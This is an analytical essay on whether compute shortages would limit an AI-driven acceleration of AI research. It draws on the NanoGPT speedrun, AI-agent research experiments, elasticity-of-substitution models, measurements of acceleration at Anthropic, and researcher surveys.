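In one clear case, small experiments misled the whole field. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on larger models and little on extra training data. At the sizes they tested, their rule was about as efficient as the one the Chinchilla study proposed two years later. At the scale of training in 2023, following it would have wasted nearly three quarters of the compute. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models, and partly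 to parameters Kaplan's team hadn't counted and a poor setting for the start of training. More careful work at the same scale could have prevented at least some of the mistake.

Tom Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few experiments can now be as large as the biggest training runs. Josephson calls this a fair point but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. At the speed Meta reported for Behemoth, 100 H100s do about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a day, about 150 times as much as it took to train the larger original transformer. Josephson thinks medium-sized experiments like these are probably enough to identify promising methods without constant full-size runs.

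That position seems the most plausible, and it weakens the critics' argument but doesn't refute it. Trials at a hundredth or a thousandth of full size would greatly shorten the hypothetical search. But the smallest informative experiment may grow as the largest models do. Companies with few chips would then fall behind in finding methods as well as in using them.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition that shows what people can discover with experiments that use very little compute. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model on eight H100s and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible. They may change almost anything else about the training. METR (2026) describes how 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes by March 2026. In June, Wang (2026) reported that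 an AI system built by the company Recursive had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, about 35 times faster than the original 45 minutes.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes nearly all of the gain to doing less arithmetic rather than to running the same arithmetic faster. The speedrun therefore mostly tests training methods.

The third record introduced Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters). Muon treats a whole table of parameters together and evens out the proposed change so that a few directions don't dominate it. The developers of two far larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Each speedrun training run took at most six GPU-hours at the time, or about $13 at the rental rate Epoch used for OpenAI. This is good evidence that someone can discover an important method on a tiny budget, though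 the large models' developers presumably still had to check that it worked for them.

Muon is the only speedrun invention that METR names as having been used in models of that size. With help from Claude, METR classified every record by the source of its main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas another 3.0 times and inventions 1.6 times. Much of the early progress was therefore catching up with published research. Inventions became more common later, making up a third of the records. Progress also came in bursts. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the time stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

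Anyone can now repeat the June result with about ten GPU-minutes, which would cost 36 cents at the same rental price, but finding it cost far more. In a second study, METR (2026) estimated that the records up to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours of human work, worth $250,000, not counting the published research the contestants drew on. A change copied from elsewhere took about two hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, and an original one took roughly eight times as long. These figures are rough because they come largely from a language model's estimates. For one record, the model's estimate was about 7 hours, while the contributor remembered 40.

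Most of the work went into ideas that failed. One contributor spent about three days of a Christmas break trying some 30 ideas before finding one that worked, a new form of attention that made training 3.1% faster. Yet the two contributors METR interviewed, who had set 25 of the records, had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Their success rate was low, as Bob expects in the debate about ideas-limited research, but each failure cost so little that compute hardly held them back.

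The speedrun provides little evidence about problems where one trial takes weeks on thousands of chips. Changes that improve a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, and the list of records leaves out everything that failed. The speedrun also covers only the first stage of training, on plain text. In two analyses that METR cites, efficiency at the scale of GPT-2 grew by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, compared with 2.8 in the 22,000-fold estimate. The periods and methods differ, but Gundlach and colleagues would expect slower progress at small scale.

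### AI agents with a research budget

If AI systems can come up with ideas, compute might become the main limit on research, even in areas where it isn't the main limit for people. Several groups have tested this by giving AI agents a research problem and a fixed amount of hardware or money.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports one such test, which the company runs on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

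The 52-fold gain is impressive, but it is a gain in the speed of code for a small model, which needn't lead to a better way of training a large one. It doesn't mean that Claude does AI research 52 times faster, or 13 times better than a person. Anthropic chose the goal and the measure of success, and it gives no figure for what people would achieve with more time. A person's fourfold gain within a working day suggests that the starting code had a lot of room for improvement.

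METR asked six agents to improve the speedrun record of March 2026, starting from code that people had already spent two years improving. Each agent could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPU time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The competition's maintainer judged that only 50% to 60% of these gains came from changes he would accept, and described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

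METR expresses the result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and the agent would do equally well. At its estimate of $2,500 of human work per 1% improvement in speed, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Above those budgets, people would achieve more for the same money. If the human cost per 1% is $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it is $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. METR counted the agents' GPU time but not the contestants', and running experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks a more economical set-up would have achieved the same gains for less money, but probably not larger gains. A shortage of chips probably didn't hold the agents back, since they found little despite having far more hardware than most contestants used.

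Agents do better when they can build on other people's ideas. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on a version of the competition that counts training steps instead of time. They made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 H200 hours, and reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. They could read the human contestants' public entries, and staff intervened about 100 times. When staff required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on their starting point.

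In August 2026, Prime Intellect removed internet access and tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on eight H200s. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives 3,290 steps as the starting point and 2,600 as the latest human record. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap, and made half of that progress on the first day. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% of the gap and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

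Most of the models tried similar ideas, and their results differed mainly because of how they ran their experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run or attributed failures to the idea when their own programming errors had caused them. Better models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after changing the rest of the recipe. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. The best models stayed ahead when Prime Intellect compared them after equal numbers of experiments, so better judgement about experiments made up for some compute. But two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day, and the company continued only the most promising runs, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable.

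None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Even without internet access, a model can still draw on what it read in training. METR saw this when it started agents from a record set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named techniques from later records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* deliberately tests reproduction. An agent gets the code for one record, with or without hints, and has to recreate the next improvement. An agent that does this well could save researchers a lot of work, but its score doesn't show how many trials it would need to find something nobody knows.

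Results also vary widely between tests. Another company, Intology, gave agents about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access, and they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. METR found four entries in the official record list up to April 2026 that credited an AI system together with a person. It rated none of the ideas as deep, though one system noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed.

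Anthropic argues that agents don't need brilliant ideas, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It believes that large-scale research depends mostly on how fast researchers can run experiments and how many they can run at once. If that is right and agents make the human work nearly free, compute would be the main cost, which is the opposite of what the speedrun contestant experienced.

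Anthropic's own example shows why the cost of large experiments may be hard to avoid. The company asked Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly when Anthropic tried it on production-scale models.

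## Economic estimates: can research labour replace compute?

If AI agents make the human side of research almost free, what that is worth depends on how well labour can stand in for chips. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of question. For AI research, it combines research compute K and labour L into a single quantity, effective research effort F:

F = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

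Here α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much a company changes its mix of compute and researchers when their relative price changes. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and the company then uses 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. The formula assumes that σ is the same for every mix of the two inputs, so economists call it the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) model.

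When σ is 1 or more, extra labour can raise research effort without limit, even with no added compute. When σ is below 1, fixed compute limits how much extra labour can help. Suppose a company starts with one unit each of labour and compute, weighted equally, so that F is 1. If ρ is −0.2, σ is about 0.83. As L grows and compute stays fixed, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, and F approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Unlimited labour would therefore make research at most 32 times faster.

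| σ | ρ | 4 times the labour | 12 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The table shows how many times faster research becomes as labour grows and compute stays fixed. Quadrupling labour speeds up research by a factor of between 1.6 and 2 for every σ listed, so we can learn little about the ceiling on this speedup from modest increases in labour.

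The ceiling also depends on α. If a company divides its spending efficiently between the two inputs, α equals compute's share of that spending, which was 72% at Z.ai in the first half of 2025. With α at 0.72 and ρ still at −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to about 5.

### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies actually bought. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. Then they fitted

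ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w their wage and r the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The fitted σ is 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. They did this because researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those experiments grow as the models do. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the margin of error includes zero, at which labour is useless without a matching number of experiments.

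Both versions rest on the fact that wages were a shrinking share of spending. Raw compute got cheaper and still took up a larger share of budgets, so buyers must have been buying much more of it in place of labour. Full-size experiments got more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If the price of a FLOP halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, for example, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Buyers still spent a larger share of their budgets on these experiments, so they probably can't do without them.

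Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results, though they consider the data for the raw-compute version somewhat better. However, adding training compute to the equation completely changes σ, which shouldn't happen if that version is right. Which version applies depends on whether small experiments predict what works at full size.

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, at every company and in every year, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong". As a result of the assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why it accounts for 98% of the variation.

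The company accounts suggest a very different ratio. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute in 2024 as on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, because the equation's constant term absorbs it. But the ratio can change quickly, as it probably did when OpenAI gave GPT-5 a smaller final run than GPT-4.5. If experiments' share of compute was already rising before 2024, the true σ for raw compute would be higher than 2.58, and the second estimate would have little meaning.

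| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute priced differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the σ of 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of 1. That value would put a ceiling on research, although a distant one of roughly 300 times with equal weights. The estimate's margin of error includes 1, so it doesn't establish a ceiling. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to rule out a σ below 1. The staff numbers include people in operations and product teams, and for many years the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The study is a useful first attempt at measuring σ, but it leaves open whether σ is above or below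 1.

### When progress would run away

Whitfill and Wu's reason for estimating σ was to find out whether AI systems that improve AI algorithms could set off runaway growth without any new chips. They describe the improvement of algorithms by

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ shows whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for people getting in each other's way or duplicating work.

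Now suppose someone invents an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, so labour grows along with A. The extra labour improves the algorithms further. Whether this loop runs away depends on σ:

| σ | Growth runs away if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

With invented values of 0.5 for φ, 0.7 for λ and 0.5 for α, growth runs away if σ is above 1, because φ + λ is 1.2, which exceeds the threshold of 1. If σ is exactly 1, the relevant sum is φ + αλ, which is only 0.85, so growth does not run away. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off at the ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. That would mean that even a fixed team of humans could produce runaway growth, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

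With a σ of 0.83, the feedback loop would eventually fade rather than lead to runaway growth, but research could still become ten or twenty times faster before that. People who want to know whether society will have time to adapt may care more about how large the speed-up gets than about whether it has a limit.

### Davidson's case against an early limit

One study of American manufacturing put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that if σ were similar in AI research, limited compute would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved even tenfold. In a 2025 note for Forethought, Tom Davidson calculated that a σ of 0.7 implies a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Estimates from other parts of the economy gave him ceilings between 2 and 100 times that pace.

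Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by only about a factor of two, whereas a huge increase in the number of AI systems doing research would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also count workers without considering that AI workers might become smarter or think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best one. Few people were surveyed, and they were guessing about human talent, but the result suggests that the number of workers alone leaves out something important.

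Davidson also points out that σ tends to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses can't do much with a sudden influx of workers at first, but later reorganise to make use of them. Factories might take decades to do this, but fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks. In the extreme case, labour would replace compute entirely because the AIs would do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, but Davidson admits that this isn't feasible. It wouldn't save chips anyway, because AI workers run on chips themselves and would use far more computing power than the experiment they were imitating.

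A stronger argument is that if researchers need compute to run experiments, the number of experiments can grow along with research labour, even on the same chips. If better algorithms halve the compute per experiment, researchers can run twice as many. Sceptics reply that this is true only of experiments on models at a given level of ability. They argue that the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, because companies also use better algorithms to make the frontier model more capable.

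Davidson replies that small experiments can be enough, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed as near-frontier experiments have become rarer. But if most of that progress came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, it may have continued only because training runs kept growing, and they would stop growing if compute were fixed.

Davidson relies even more on the ceilings themselves. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and rather implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. They could improve every part of the software, design much better experiments and stop failing ones early. From these ceilings, he infers that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1. This estimate depends on his intuition about the ceiling, so a sceptic can accept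 a low ceiling instead, a position Davidson thinks is worth exploring.

His last argument is that the CES formula treats research progress as limited by its scarcest input, while AI developers may have several separate ways to make progress. If large experiments become a bottleneck, they could work on better data or better software around existing models. Compute would then stop an acceleration only if it limited all of these approaches.

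He concludes that a shortage of compute probably won't stop an acceleration in its early stages but could well do so later. He says it makes little difference early on whether ρ is −0.2 or 0. By the formula, though, a thousand times the labour speeds up research tenfold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if it is 0. Both outcomes would be dramatic, but the difference is large for anyone trying to predict dates.

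Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) will at some point grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, that would be more than ten years of progress in one. Epoch's ceiling of a sixfold speed-up would rule this out, but a 32-fold ceiling would not.

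### Work that can't all happen at once

Doubling both a company's researchers and its chips might not double the speed of its research. Two factories can make twice as many cars as one, but two research teams may discover the same algorithm. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual growth models handle this badly. These models represent diminishing returns with an exponent, λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the research effort makes progress ten times as fast, and a million times the effort makes it a thousand times as fast. The models therefore imply that enough researchers could achieve any speed of progress.

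Trammell instead assumes that useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that people and AIs know how to divide up and put back together. He calls this know-how "parallelisation technology". One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents, which lets a single project use more compute at once.

Part of the limit comes from experiments. A training run is a long sequence of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish any one of them sooner. It also can't skip the sequence by testing every possible model at once, because even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions.

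The rest of the limit comes from coordination. A million AI researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model can share code and records instantly, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-off improvement in coordination. But the copies also share blind spots. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

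The effect of automation then depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing research effort, the conventional forecast of an explosion is unaffected. If it falls behind the research effort but still outpaces technology in general, the explosion comes more slowly. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't claim to know which case applies, and hardly anyone has studied it. He proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and seeing when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

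This limit would cause delays that look like a shortage of compute but that more chips wouldn't fix. In the hypothetical search from the opening section, the 100,000 trials can run in any order. If each design depended on the previous result, the length of each trial would limit how fast the search could go, and most of the million chips would be idle.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the whole loop without first settling how labour and compute combine. They consider three responses:

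1. how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows
2. how much research effort grows when AI models become more capable
3. how much more capable the models become when algorithms improve

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. If the product of all three is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of people and chips.

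They set the first elasticity to 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort going into them both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They base the third on Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI), setting it to 6.5 because multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds around 6.5 points. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, while studies from early 2025 hadn't clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though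 the loops seem to be getting stronger.

The 9% figure is generous, since engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them and their own work is only part of research. The 15% threshold is also uncertain, and one new measurement could move it in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of how fast algorithms improve: 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year. If the highest is right, the threshold falls to about 7%, and their own comparison would put AI companies past it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grows sixfold a year, the threshold rises to about 25%.

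A shortage of compute could weaken the loop in more than one place. AI researchers add less to research effort if they have to wait for experiments. Better algorithms may also be worth less without larger training runs. To illustrate this, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the capability of the models, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase C until T grows. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this is at least somewhat true in practice. But researchers may have found so many methods that favour large training runs because their companies kept making the runs larger. If the number of chips were fixed, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as many university groups do now.

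An acceleration can also stall because AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose AI can make only half of a training run's calculations, measured by cost, more efficient. Even if AI cut the cost of that half to nothing, the run would still cost half as much as before. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low apples and leave the rest. METR's speedrun experiment is consistent with this, because the agents' progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people could still find improvements.

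Two of the economists, who work at METR, draw a less reassuring conclusion in a note METR published about the paper in July. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Compute needn't stay fixed, because more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. That loop is slower than an improvement in software, but it is already operating at Anthropic and OpenAI.

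The time it takes to build each new model also limits the feedback. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold similar to that of Cunningham and colleagues but adds a delay before an improved model can help with research. If each gain leads to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next generation, and each generation takes six months, gains can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year (1.5²), however many chips and researchers the company adds. In his simplest model, extra compute speeds up progress but doesn't affect whether the threshold has been reached. A company can therefore cross it before anyone notices an acceleration, or make rapid progress without crossing it. Several companies that learn from one another can also cross it together when none would alone.

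### How fast is Anthropic moving?

Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of these economic models, because AI now does much of its research labour. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Claude did at least large parts of the task in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were active at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess AI's work.

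OpenAI is changing in a similar way. According to a chart on Willison's blog (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August. That would come to $150,000 over 250 working days.

As late as July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", according to the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's estimates have since risen. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress had become at least 1.5 times as fast.

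On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It estimates that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes unreleased models. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

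So far, AI has mostly sped up the work of Anthropic's own staff. In informal polls and interviews, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure was half that a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5.

A shortage of compute could explain why progress is only about twice as fast if people really are 12 times as productive. In the CES model with equal weights and fixed compute, 12 times the labour makes research 1.8 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 3.5 times as fast if σ is 1. An observed speed-up of 1.9 times would imply a σ near 0.5 and a ceiling of little more than 2 times on the speed-up from adding labour alone. But if productivity has really risen only fourfold, the same observation implies a σ of about 0.83 and a ceiling of 32 times. The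 estimates of σ and the ceiling therefore depend heavily on the productivity figure, which comes from informal polls.

There are good reasons to distrust that number. In May, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and said that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR considers that survey a flawed kind of evidence too. People may also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, which makes them feel far more productive than they are.

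The remaining human work could also slow progress. If AI made 26% of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if coding had taken half their time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most have doubled their output of code. So the eightfold increase means that code can partly replace other work, unless much of the code is of little use.

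Kwa's model allows two explanations. Coding may have become at least 23 times as fast while other tasks held researchers back, or the speed-up may have been smaller and the extra code more valuable. In either case, the bottleneck he considers is within labour, so it would exist even if chips were free. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

It's also hard to tell whether the acceleration shows that labour can replace compute, because the two grew together. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out experiment compute. Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Some of that paid for Claude's own work, and some presumably paid for more experiments.

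METR saw no strong evidence that a lack of experiment compute, training compute, data or new ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This counts against the view that compute is already a hard limit. But METR says it isn't confident in this assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The benchmarks also cover well-specified tasks, and AI may be better at improving performance on these than at improving the broader abilities an AGI would need.

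Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of the conclusions but says it's hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

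Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to separate the effects of labour and compute. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Running the same experiment with AI agents instead of people would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

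## What researchers and forecasters judge

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers questions of this kind. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 people who had published at one of two leading conferences answered some or all of the questions, a response rate of 17%. Some respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if there had been less of one input.

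| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Half as many researchers | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

Hardware seems to matter more than twice as much as researchers, but the two cuts differ in size. The hardware question ends with chips four times as expensive as the real ones, while the question about researchers only halves their number. Suppose progress is proportional to each input raised to some power. Losing 60% of progress with a quarter of the compute gives a power of 0.66, and losing 25% with half the researchers gives 0.42. Hardware still comes out ahead, though by less. (The price difference would have opened up gradually, so the respondents may have valued hardware even more than 0.66 suggests.)

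The answers also don't separate experiments from final training runs. Cheaper chips let researchers test more ideas and let companies train larger models with existing ideas, so someone who thinks experiments hardly matter could still have answered 60%.

AI Impacts repeated the exercise in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), in which 2,778 researchers took part, a response rate of 15%. Hardware costs again had the largest estimated effect, while researcher effort and algorithms had the smallest. The survey team thought the effects were too similar for cheap computing to be the dominant cause of progress. They also suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%.

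Other results also suggest that the wording affects these answers a great deal. In the same survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. A median of 25% or 60% for an imagined past decade deserves similar caution.

In 2023, 299 respondents judged an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of these, 53% gave the argument about even odds or better. This is consistent with the low value respondents put on extra researchers, provided AI adds enough of them. If progress scales with research labour to the power of 0.42, a tenfold speed-up takes about 260 times the labour.

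### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has guessed how much a shortage of compute would slow research itself. Drawing partly on poll questions, he thought that people who work on AI capabilities would be about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, once they had adapted. If speed rises as a power of compute, that power is log₁₀ 2.5, or about 0.4. He gave the remaining 0.6 to labour:

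research speed ∝ K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here K is compute and L is labour. By this estimate, halving compute would make research 24% slower, and cutting it to a hundredth would make it 6.3 times slower. Doubling compute would make research 1.3 times as fast, while doubling labour would make it 1.5 times as fast, so compute matters a lot but labour matters somewhat more. The survey medians give compute more weight than labour, perhaps because respondents were also counting the benefit of larger final runs.

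Greenblatt used the estimate to ask whether AI systems could improve their own algorithms at an accelerating pace on a fixed number of chips. He accepted a reader's correction to his first calculation. The corrected version starts from his figures for recent annual growth: fourfold for compute, 1.6-fold for labour after allowing for people getting in each other's way, and about 3.5-fold for algorithmic efficiency.

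1. The combined input grew by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3-fold a year.
2. Each doubling of that input therefore came with about 1.5 doublings of efficiency (ln 3.5 / ln 2.3).
3. If chips are fixed and labour grows in step with efficiency, only labour's share of 0.6 counts, which gives 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and gradually slows down if it is 0.9. The result depends heavily on the initial guess about how much slower researchers would be with a tenth of the compute. It is 1.17 if they would be twice as slow and 0.72 if they would be three times as slow. Greenblatt also came to think that better algorithms increase useful labour more than proportionally, because they make the AI researchers smarter as well as cheaper to run. If labour grows with the square of efficiency, 0.9 becomes 1.8. He had put the chance of such an acceleration at roughly 50%,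 and this calculation gives little reason to be more confident in either direction.

### Five researchers and a 900-fold increase in labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined that each of their colleagues was replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In this scenario, compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on separate compute. Epoch AI's 2024 interviews instead covered which tasks make up AI research and when AI might take them over.

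Most of them said the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. They still expected progress to speed up, though they disagreed widely about how much.

| Researcher | Normal progress, and time needed in the scenario | Speed-up | Gain from using smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2 years | 1.5× | 5% |
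| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3× | More than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20× | 10× |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 years | 10× | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year | 3× | 15–20% |

The two researchers who expected the most from smaller experiments also estimated the two largest speed-ups. With only five people, that could be chance, but it would also fit if they disagree about compute mostly because they disagree about whether small experiments are informative. One interviewee warned that some methods work only at scale. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers may not improve GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-3.

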